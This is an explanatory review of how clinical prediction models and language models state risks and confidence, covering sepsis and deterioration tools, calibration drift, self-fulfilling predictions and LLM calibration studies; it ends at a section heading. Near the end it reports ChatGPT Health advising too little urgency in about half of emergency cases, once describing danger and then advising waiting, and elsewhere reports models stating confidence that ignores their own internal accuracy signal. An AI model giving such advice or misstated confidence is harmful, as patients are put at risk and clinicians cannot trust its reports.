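Epic told its customers that the first version of its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel and colleagues pooled three independent studies, covering 11 sites, and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

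Part of the gap between Epic's figures and these comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. On this account, Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it tested the tool against a different definition.

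The second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital system retrain the model on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four systems that had done so. The new version did better than the old one everywhere. The table gives results per hospital visit, with the threshold set at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

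| Hospital system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems, so hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds, even when they use the same product. These results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

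The new version's high AUCs are also partly due to easy cases. In the Massachusetts study the overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, hardly any of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom sepsis is harder to predict, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which doctors commonly do when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore reflect suspicions that doctors already had.

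The Deterioration Index has a better record than the first sepsis model. Its pooled AUC was 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But results varied widely, even within one organisation. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) tested it at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system, where its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues also wanted to compare calibration but could not, because most of the 22 studies they found did not report it.

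### AI at the triage desk

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage published up to the end of 2025. Four of them tested how well AI predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults at emergency departments, with a pooled AUC of 0.874. The studies differed so much that the AUC in a new hospital could plausibly lie between 0.80 and 0.92. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.12 higher than the alternative's.

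Ashour and El-Banna list poor reporting of calibration among the main weaknesses of this research. The pooled AUC therefore supports using such tools to order a queue, but not to show a percentage to a patient or doctor. They also projected that, in 10,000 emergency visits, AI triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. If those figures are about right, each extra case found would come with three or four false alarms, which many departments would accept. But the projections rely on assumed thresholds, and no hospital has observed these results.

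Some hospitals use TriageGO, a triage tool that suggests an urgency level to the nurse. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared visits before and after three emergency departments introduced it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) later examined its costs. Three of the cost study's eight authors work for Danaher Diagnostics, part of the group that owns the product. This does not prove bias, but it is a reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the result, particularly when the design is a before-and-after comparison.

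### What before-and-after studies can show

RWJBarnabas Health set the Deterioration Index to alert rapid response teams automatically when a patient reached the highest-risk category. In a 2026 study, Thomas Nahass and colleagues examined 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals. The share who died fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The teams visited patients in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

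The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. Adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records.

Something besides the alerts probably contributed to the adjusted fall in deaths. If the alerts had caused all of it, then among 1,000 high-risk patients, the teams would have seen about 122 more and prevented about 33 deaths, or one for every four extra patients seen. That would be a remarkable success rate for a bedside visit, especially as the Minnesota reviewers found so little preventable deterioration. The hospitals had also trained their staff and changed how they responded to warnings, and the researchers credit the combination. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group was also still moving its hospitals onto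 Epic's records system when it began to validate the index.

The definition of "high-risk" can also create an apparent improvement. If staff start measuring vital signs more often, the index may catch brief bad readings it used to miss, and more patients with milder illness will reach the red category. The death rate in that category then falls even if no lives are saved. A before-and-after study can show that a system is workable, that staff responded to it and that deaths didn't rise. Researchers need a comparison with patients from the same period who did not get the alerts to attribute a fall in deaths to them.

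Patients who score just below the alert threshold are nearly as ill as those who score just above it, but only the second group sets off an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compared these groups, a method called regression discontinuity, on four wards of an academic hospital where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to confer. At the threshold, escalations of care were about 10 percentage points less common with the alert than without it, though the confidence interval ran from about 1 to 20 points.

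This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. The outcome is also ambiguous because it included calls to the rapid response team, and a nurse who has just conferred with a doctor has less need to call the team. At RWJBarnabas, where alerts went straight to the teams, more calls were a sign that the system was working.

A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. One that began in February 2026, listed on the trial-tracking site Syfrah, is due to include 150,000 patients and show clinicians new risk scores for deterioration. Its main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises, which will show whether staff respond to the scores but not whether the scores save lives.

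### Why calibration drifts

A model that was accurate when a hospital bought it can become inaccurate without any change in its formula. One cause is better treatment. If a new drug halves every patient's odds of death, patients whose risk was 30% now have a risk of 18%, and those at 60% now have a risk of 43%, but the model still gives the old figures. A hospital that monitors only the AUC will not notice, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and their order stays the same.

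In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and applied them to admissions over the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but they began to overstate the risk as kidney injury became less common. The error grew steadily in the regression models and stayed small in the more flexible ones, such as random forests.

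A change in the mix of patients can affect a model's alerts much faster. In spring 2020, hospitals postponed routine surgery and filled with people who had COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert from Epic's first sepsis model on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. Many of these patients were very ill, so the rise alone doesn't show how many alerts were wrong. But the alert threshold had been chosen for the old mix of patients, and it now flagged more than twice the share of patients each day.

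Changes in coding or definitions can shift a model's calibration even when patients and treatment stay the same. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same visits. They counted 5,832 cases under the definition common in research and 2,366 under the one used for American hospital quality reports. If a hospital switched from the research definition to the reporting one, its recorded sepsis rate would fall by more than half, and a model calibrated to the old definition would appear to overstate the risk.

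Calibration doesn't always drift over time. The 4C Deterioration model stayed calibrated through Britain's second wave of COVID-19, even though treatment had changed. Dutta and colleagues also found no drift, but they checked only weekly measures of ranking and precision, over less than six months. Neither measure involves comparing the scores with the actual risks, so the check could have missed the kind of drift that Davis and colleagues found.

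### Predictions that bring about the death they predict

Records can also mislead because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% risk of death. Their doctors withdraw life support from all of them, and they all die. If treatment had continued, 30 would have lived, so the true risk under treatment was 70%.

The hospital's records show 100 deaths where the model predicted 90. Anyone checking its calibration would conclude that it was slightly too optimistic, and recalibration would raise the estimate for the next patients to nearly 100%. The Brier score points the same way:

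| | If doctors treat all 100 | If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 70 | 100 |
| Brier score for a stated risk of 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Brier score for a stated risk of 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The honest estimate of a 70% chance of survival scores better than the alternative if the patients receive treatment, and much worse if they do not. A proper score rewards accurate prediction of what will happen, and once doctors have decided to stop treatment, the patient will die. But the family needed to know the patient's chances if treatment continued.

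The AUC improves too. If we add 100 patients with a stated risk of 40%, of whom 40 die, the AUC for all 200 patients is 0.65 when doctors treat everyone. If doctors withdraw treatment from the first group, 30 patients who could have lived die. Their deaths raise the AUC to 0.86, which makes the model's ranking look much better.

Doctors don't have to act on every prediction for this to happen. If they withdrew life support from 67 of the 100 patients, chosen without regard to who would recover, and treated the other 33, about 23 of those 33 would die. That would bring the total to 90 deaths, and the model would look perfectly calibrated.

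*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a general proof that using some prediction models harms patients even though the models' AUC stays the same or improves. One example is radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours may die sooner but respond better to radiation, so withholding it from those with the worst prognosis may deny it to the patients it would help most.

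They also prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has been useless for decisions. Suppose 40% of patients with a predicted 40% risk of death died before the model was introduced, and 40% still die now that doctors act on the prediction. Acting on it has not changed that group's overall death rate. Stable calibration in a model meant to save lives is therefore a reason to ask whether anyone has benefited, though hospitals usually take it as good news.

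Predictions of death can easily become self-fulfilling in intensive care, where many deaths follow a decision to stop treatment. In *Mortality associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for patients with severe traumatic brain injury* (2011), Turgeon, Lauzier and colleagues studied 720 patients at six Canadian trauma centres. Of those who died in hospital, 70% died after doctors withdrew life support, and the share ranged from 45% to 87% between centres. A model trained on such records learns how readily local doctors withdraw life support as well as the effects of the injury.

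In *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest*, Elmer, Torres and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate how many deaths result from withdrawing life support early. In a third of the hospital deaths they studied, doctors had withdrawn it within three days because they expected severe brain damage. By comparing these patients with similar ones whose treatment continued, the researchers estimated that early withdrawal might cause about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, and that nearly 1,500 of these people might have recovered well enough to function. Doctors may have seen signs of a poor outcome that were not recorded in the database, in which case the two groups were less similar than they appeared and the true number is lower.

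A death after treatment is withdrawn doesn't prove that the decision was a mistake. Many people would refuse months of intensive care for a small chance of surviving with severe disability, so a family may stop treatment even if the stated risk is correct. The harm in the example comes from telling families the risk is 90% when it is 70%, and from records that hide the error afterwards.

A milder version of this problem can affect any model whose outcome depends on what staff do. The standard research definition counts patients as having sepsis only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so the patient meets the definition and the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they are reassured that sepsis rates didn't change when the new version replaced the old. However, the old version also sent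 alerts, so the earlier rates may already have included the effect.

Transfer to intensive care also depends on clinicians' decisions. The share of deteriorations that the Deterioration Index caught among American Indian and Alaska Native patients was about 0.64 times the share it caught among White patients. Byrd and colleagues point out that hospitals might have been sending White patients to intensive care sooner at the same level of illness. In that case, the gap would reflect unequal care rather than a fault in the model. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 33 deteriorations among American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

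### Warnings that look like false alarms

Effective warnings can make an accurate model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and a hospital sends its emergency team to everyone at 30% or above. The team prevents half of the deteriorations, so 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. The records show a stated risk of 40%, an actual rate of 20% and 80 apparent false alarms. Twenty of those 80 patients would have deteriorated without the team, but nobody can tell which ones.

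A hospital that recalibrates on these records will lower the estimate to 20%. That is below its threshold, so the team stops visiting, and deterioration returns to 40 in 100 patients. The next recalibration raises the estimate back to 40%, and the cycle can repeat. The 20% estimate is accurate for patients the team visits, but the hospital used it to decide whether to visit them.

The death rate among patients in the red category at RWJBarnabas has fallen. If the alerts caused that fall, the index will look like a worse predictor of death as they save more lives. If a model instead leads doctors to give up on patients it rates as high risk, the resulting deaths will make it look more accurate. Outcomes recorded after deployment therefore can't show by themselves whether a model needs correcting.

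### Keeping the evidence usable

The simplest remedy is to test a model silently before anyone sees its output, as the hospitals in Minnesota and Massachusetts did. The results show what happens under ordinary care without the alerts. But they go out of date as patients and treatments change, and a silent test is hard to repeat once staff rely on the system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

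A hospital can avoid that problem by hiding the score for a small random share of patients from the first day and using only those patients to check calibration. This is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts help. If good evidence shows that they save lives, hiding them becomes hard to justify, and comparing patients on either side of the threshold is a reasonable substitute.

Recording treatment decisions would also help. A database should show whether a patient died despite full treatment or after doctors withdrew it, who decided, when, and whether they had seen a predicted risk. Leaving out everyone whose treatment was withdrawn would make the illness look less deadly than it is, because those patients were often the most severely ill. Researchers can instead estimate the risk of death if treatment continued by comparing patients whose records differ only in that decision.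 The estimate will be only as good as the records, and researchers can't make one for a type of patient from whom doctors always withdraw treatment.

The strongest protection for decisions to end life support is to withhold a new prediction from the people deciding until researchers have tested it. Doctors can also agree to continue treatment for a fixed period before judging the outlook, unless the patient would not have wanted this. Some patients who would have died anyway spend longer in intensive care, and their families wait longer for an answer, but the hospital learns how many patients with a stated risk of 90% wake up.

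## Probabilities stated by language models

A percentage from a general language model, unlike one from a hospital's prediction model, can mean two different things.

### Confidence in an answer and risk to a patient

Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of dying in hospital, and a doctor asks a language model whether the patient will die. The best answer is "no". A well-calibrated model would be 70% confident in that answer, because "no" is correct for about 70 of 100 such patients. A doctor who sees only "70%" beside the patient's name could easily mistake the model's confidence in its answer for the patient's risk of dying.

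When a model states its confidence in a yes-or-no answer, the doctor can work out the probability it gives to the other answer. Most questions don't allow this. If a model is 80% confident that a patient has pneumonia, the doctor can't work out from that figure how likely the patient is to die of it.

A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may be poorly calibrated on patients. An exam question has a known answer, so any doubt comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and a model without gaps could rightly be 100% confident. A patient's outcome may be uncertain even to a perfectly informed model, whose best estimate might be a 30% chance of death. To arrive at that estimate, the model also needs some idea of how often similar patients die in that hospital, which textbooks don't contain.

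Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested one model on both tasks. MedJev is a small open model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. On exam questions and published diagnostic cases, its confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.063. When the researchers asked for the risk of death in hospital, using records from a Boston hospital, the ECE was 0.286. Few hospital patients die, so an average gap of nearly 29 percentage points must come mainly from risks that are far too high. Yet the model ranked the patients very well. Its AUC was 0.926, compared with 0.902 for a conventional model trained on outcomes from the same database. (The developers had adapted MedJev on clinical notes from that database, which may have helped.)

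### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 on about 2,500 questions from the American medical licensing exam, asking for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models mostly gave multiples of five above 80, whether their answers were right or wrong. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100% confidence but got about 60% of the questions right. When stated confidence was used to tell right answers from wrong ones, the AUC ranged from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.70 for GPT-4o.

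A second method is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Some developers let users see these probabilities. In the same study, the probability of the answer's letter predicted whether the answer was correct better than stated confidence did for all nine models, with an AUC of 0.87 for GPT-4o. But the useful differences in probability were tiny. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounded to 100%, and 98% of answers above it were correct, compared with 66% below it. The advantage over stated confidence may not extend to other kinds of question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports an ECE of about 0.7 for token probabilities on maths problems, much worse than for the same models' stated confidence.

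Token probabilities are a poor substitute for a patient's risk. Gao, Myers and colleagues put the warning in the title of a 2024 paper: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". (A pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes in.) The models of that time are now history, but better models don't remove the distinction. Suppose developers reward a model for correct answers to "Will this patient die?", and it writes "yes" with probability s for patients whose risk is 30%. The chance of a correct answer is

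0.3s + 0.7(1 − s) = 0.7 − 0.4s

Accuracy is highest when s, the token probability of "yes", is zero. A model trained to maximum accuracy would therefore always write "no" for these patients, even though 30 in 100 of them will die.

Wording can also change a token probability for the same patient. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each would survive for more than 90 days. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording and 36% with another, but only 16% died. The cut-offs for predicting death that gave the most correct predictions were 0.998 or higher, so even a 99% token probability of death was too low to justify predicting it. GPT-4o's tendency to answer "yes" for survivors in the conformal study by Shah-Mohammadi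 and colleagues also came from token probabilities.

The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. This exposes random mistakes but not those the model makes every time. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes blood thinners, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. The best models of late 2024 got about half the answers right, compared with 66% for five physicians, and each model's repeated answers matched more often than its accuracy justified.

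The share of "yes" answers a model gives when asked the same question repeatedly does not measure a patient's risk, for the same reason that token probabilities do not. If a patient has a 30% risk, a model could sensibly answer "no" every time, and the estimated risk would be zero. Asking repeatedly for a percentage avoids this problem, but the spread of the replies shows only how consistent the model is.

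### The Charité study of exam questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of stated confidence from the Charité hospital in Berlin. The researchers gave each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

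| Model | Correct answers | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The differences between specialties were larger. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A single ECE for all of medicine would not show this difference. The researchers didn't control for how hard the questions were or how debatable the official answers were, so the subject itself may not be the cause.

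Even the best figures are less impressive than they look. GPT-5's accuracy varied by only about 4 points between specialties, so if it had stated 91% confidence in every answer, its average ECE would have been about 0.03, half its actual value. Its confidence would then have been useless for finding mistakes. The instructions may have contributed to the calibration errors, since scoring the certainty of an answer isn't quite the same as giving the probability that it is correct. Chance also accounts for part of each ECE, because there were only 100 questions per specialty.

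Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, have since replaced all six, so the ranking doesn't show which chatbot to trust now. Researchers have tested both of these OpenAI models on patients.

### Forecasts for real patients

Days after a brain aneurysm bursts, some patients lose blood supply to part of the brain, a complication called delayed cerebral ischemia. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two experienced intensive care specialists at a Turkish hospital. All three saw the same records, first from day 1 and then with days 3 and 5 added. Of the 201 patients in the main analysis, 60 had the complication.

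The model's AUC rose from 0.703 with the day 1 records to 0.747 with all three days, while the specialists' AUCs ranged from 0.712 to 0.764. The model was no worse than either specialist by the study's standard, which allowed a shortfall of up to 0.10. This margin is generous, and the model had an advantage because it could give any percentage while the specialists chose between four ranges. When the researchers sorted the model's percentages into the same ranges, it no longer met the standard on day 1. An existing score for brain swelling on the first scan had an AUC of 0.716 by itself.

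The risks the model stated were fairly well calibrated. On day 1 the calibration intercept was close to zero. By day 5 it was −0.35, so a stated risk of 30% corresponded to an actual risk of about 23%. The Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, somewhat better than the 0.21 that results from assigning every patient the average risk. The study excluded anyone who died before day 5, so these results don't cover the sickest patients.

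Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each risk estimate. About a quarter of the predictions with a stated confidence of 75% or more were wrong, which is roughly what 75% should mean, so the model wasn't badly overconfident on average. But its average confidence was about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. High-confidence predictions were wrong somewhat less often than the others, but a doctor could hardly use the stated confidence to decide which predictions to check. When the researchers repeated the questions for 20 patients, the stated risks differed by an average of only 3.9 points, while the confidence figures were much less consistent.

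The model gave fewer false reassurances, calling the risk low for 3% to 12% of the patients who later had the complication, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. It did so because it was more cautious, not because it ranked patients by risk more accurately. It called the risk low in only 22% of all its assessments, while the specialists did so in about 40%. Whether that caution is useful depends on the cost of extra scans and monitoring, and so on how high the risk should be before clinicians act.

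In the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B ranked patients better than GPT-5.5 did in the Turkish study, but its probabilities were worse. With the more favourable wording, it had an average AUC of 0.858 across 11 cancers, about as good as text classifiers trained on hundreds of labelled records. Its Brier score was 0.227, worse than the score of about 0.13 that would come from giving each patient the average death rate for their type of cancer. The method may partly explain the difference between the studies, since GPT-5.5 worked through each case and wrote a percentage, while the Qwen figures were token probabilities.

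Some patients want a length of time instead of a percentage. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.6-Sol's survival predictions for patients with five types of cancer in two American databases with those of random forests trained on the survival of patients from the same database. For lung cancer in one database, the language model's predictions were wrong by an average of 2.35 years and the random forest's by 2.16 years. For prostate cancer in that database, the language model's average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 years for the random forest.

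The language model still ranked patients less accurately than the trained model for every cancer in both databases. For prostate cancer, it correctly picked which of two patients would die first about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the trained model. Forecasts that stay close to the typical survival for a disease can have a reasonably low average error, but they don't help a doctor tell which patients are in more danger. GPT-5.6-Sol also underestimated survival more over longer periods, so a patient who asked how long they had to live could get too bleak an answer. According to the paper's results section, the language model failed the calibration test in all ten comparisons, but according to its discussion, the model passed in two of them.

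Two other comparisons give reasons not to generalize from a single test. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* examined intensive care deaths after bleeding in the brain and found that language models ranked patients moderately well, but their outputs changed substantially with the instructions. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both fell on one side of a trained model's performance curve for deaths in one benchmark and on the other side in a second.

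### Why stated confidence is too high

After a model learns from text to write plausible sentences, developers tune it to follow instructions and give good answers. This tuning can raise the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar found that the untuned version of Llama 3.1 stated an average confidence of about 50% or less, and the tuned version about 88%. For Qwen2.5, the average was between 59% and 67% before tuning and 88% after. The change was less clear for a third model, Mistral.

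One cause of overconfidence is a training reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, a model that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence scores the same as one that gives it with 50%. People who rate answers may also prefer ones that sound sure.

One solution is to include the Brier score in the reward, so that a correct answer with stated confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The model, like a human forecaster, then does best by stating its true chance of being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works less well than expected. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and adjusts towards those that earn more, so it learns only from the confidence levels it tries. Three models gave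 a confidence under 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to maths questions, and their confidence was high even when they were wrong.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and claims 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other. Claiming 40% would earn 0.30 more reward on average. But Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that training pushes the model towards each confidence level in proportion to how often the model tries it, so it pushes only very weakly towards 40%. In their tests, a model trained with this reward solved 39.1% fewer problems on a harder set than on an easier one, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

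None of this explains why some models overestimate the risk of death, since a high risk isn't the same as a confident answer. Possible causes are caution and training on medical writing, which may describe deaths more often than uneventful recoveries. In the Qwen test, a change of wording nearly halved the predicted deaths, so much of the error can't have come from how the model assessed the patients.

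### An internal signal that the stated number ignores

While a language model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that uses these numbers to predict an aspect of the model's behaviour. Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts and another to predict its stated confidence. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

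In Qwen2.5, the accuracy probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, so the activations held a good deal of information about which questions it would get right. The model used almost none of this information when stating its confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions for accuracy and stated confidence had a similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, a related measure of similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with high confidence tended to accompany wrong answers.

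Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", which may be too strong. They trained their probe on questions whose answers were already marked right or wrong, so it may partly detect which questions are hard for any model. The probe also predicts whether an answer is correct, and no such signal can reveal an outcome that the patient's records don't determine.

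The evidence that models contain information missing from their answers is weaker for patients' risks. Zhan and colleagues trained a probe on 8,126 records to predict death from Qwen3-8B's activations. Its AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.858 for the model's own answer. The answer already included most of the information about who would die that a simple formula could read from the activations, but it was poorly scaled.

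### Attempts to repair the numbers

One possible remedy is to show the model similar patients and what happened to them. Zhan and colleagues added five such patients to each question. The share of patients whom the model predicted would die fell to 18%, close to the true 16%, and the Brier score improved from 0.227 to 0.144. But the AUC fell from 0.858 to 0.818, and using five randomly chosen patients instead gave an AUC almost as high, at 0.809. The model seemed to base its predictions more on the number of deaths in the examples and less on the patient's own notes. Even the improved Brier score was slightly worse than the score from predicting the average death rate for each cancer.

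Miao and Ungar instead used their accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then changed the model's activations to move its stated confidence towards that target. On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method needs access to the model's activations, so someone using a commercial chatbot can't apply it. As tested, it also averages 50 replies per question.

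Developers can also retrain the model. Wang, Luo and colleagues first train it to state a wide range of confidence levels, so that reinforcement learning has low values to work with. They report better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers with five training methods, on maths and general reasoning. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained two small models that answer questions about medical images, partly by showing them what happens to their accuracy when the image is missing. Average ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155 for one of them, MedGemma. On the hardest questions, which the models answered correctly less than a quarter of the time, training lowered MedGemma's stated confidence, but no method they tried separated right answers from wrong ones.

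CURA, the method of Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier for its low Brier score, works on patients' risks directly. Its developers first train a small medical language model on clinical notes with known outcomes. They then train 32 small classifiers on the model's output with two extra penalties. One applies when the classifiers are certain but wrong. The other pulls each patient's risk towards the outcome rate among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes, especially when those patients' outcomes were mixed.

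The Brier score improved on all five tasks that they tried. The last column here follows from how common each outcome was:

| Outcome | How common | Brier score, ordinary training | Brier score, CURA | Everyone given the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
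| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA roughly halved the score for deaths within 7 days, but giving every patient the average risk would still have scored better on all five tasks. CURA's risks are probably too high, because it keeps the loss function that gives extra weight to the rarer outcome. Poor ranking doesn't explain the result for deaths within 7 days, where CURA's AUC was 0.892.

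Wang and colleagues also report that CURA gave fewer false reassurances on four of the five tasks. A false reassurance here means that the model gave a patient a low risk with high certainty, and the patient then had the outcome. Reducing these errors helps if doctors would have sent those patients home. But a model can also reduce them by calling fewer people safe, so the count should be reported with the number of patients the model clears. When each method cleared the same share of patients, CURA missed fewer deaths than the others over most of the range. All the tests used notes from one hospital, and the developers didn't try the method on commercial chatbots.

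Ordinary recalibration may work better with less effort. Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev's risk estimates with two numbers, estimated from 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes, and the ECE for deaths in hospital fell from 0.286 to 0.007. A sample that small may include only a handful of deaths, which is enough to correct the general level of risk but not to check the estimates for the sickest patients. A low ECE is also easy to achieve when nearly everyone survives. The correction must be based on patients similar to those the model will serve. A hospital can collect those records, but a person who asks a chatbot at home about chest pain usually gets a number that nobody has corrected for people like them.

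## Tests of chatbots that advise how urgently to seek care

A person with chest pain who consults a chatbot at home usually gets advice such as "see a doctor this week" rather than a percentage. The advice still implies that the risk is above or below some threshold. Most tests compare the advice with what doctors would recommend for the same written case, so the results depend on the doctors' answers and on how the researchers posed the question.

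### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported a test of it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes (short patient descriptions) from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and gender, the obstacles to care and whether the text played down the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department now.

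ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses about emergencies. It told some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised stroke and anaphylaxis, according to the medical reference service epocrates, but playing down the symptoms shifted its advice strongly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). It chose the right level of urgency for only 35% of non-urgent cases and advised seeing a doctor in the rest.

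Some of the advice contradicted its own explanation. DHInsights (2026) reports that in one case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger and then advised the patient to wait. This can happen because a system's threshold for acting is too high, or because its advice doesn't follow from its assessment. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on which is more likely. It told models how bad each kind of mistake was, then compared the probability of an emergency they stated with their decisions to refer patients. Referring whenever the stated probability exceeded a threshold generally reproduced 80 to 100% of the decisions. Other models, at least, mostly act on their own estimates when the instructions say how bad each mistake is.

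### What the 52% consists of

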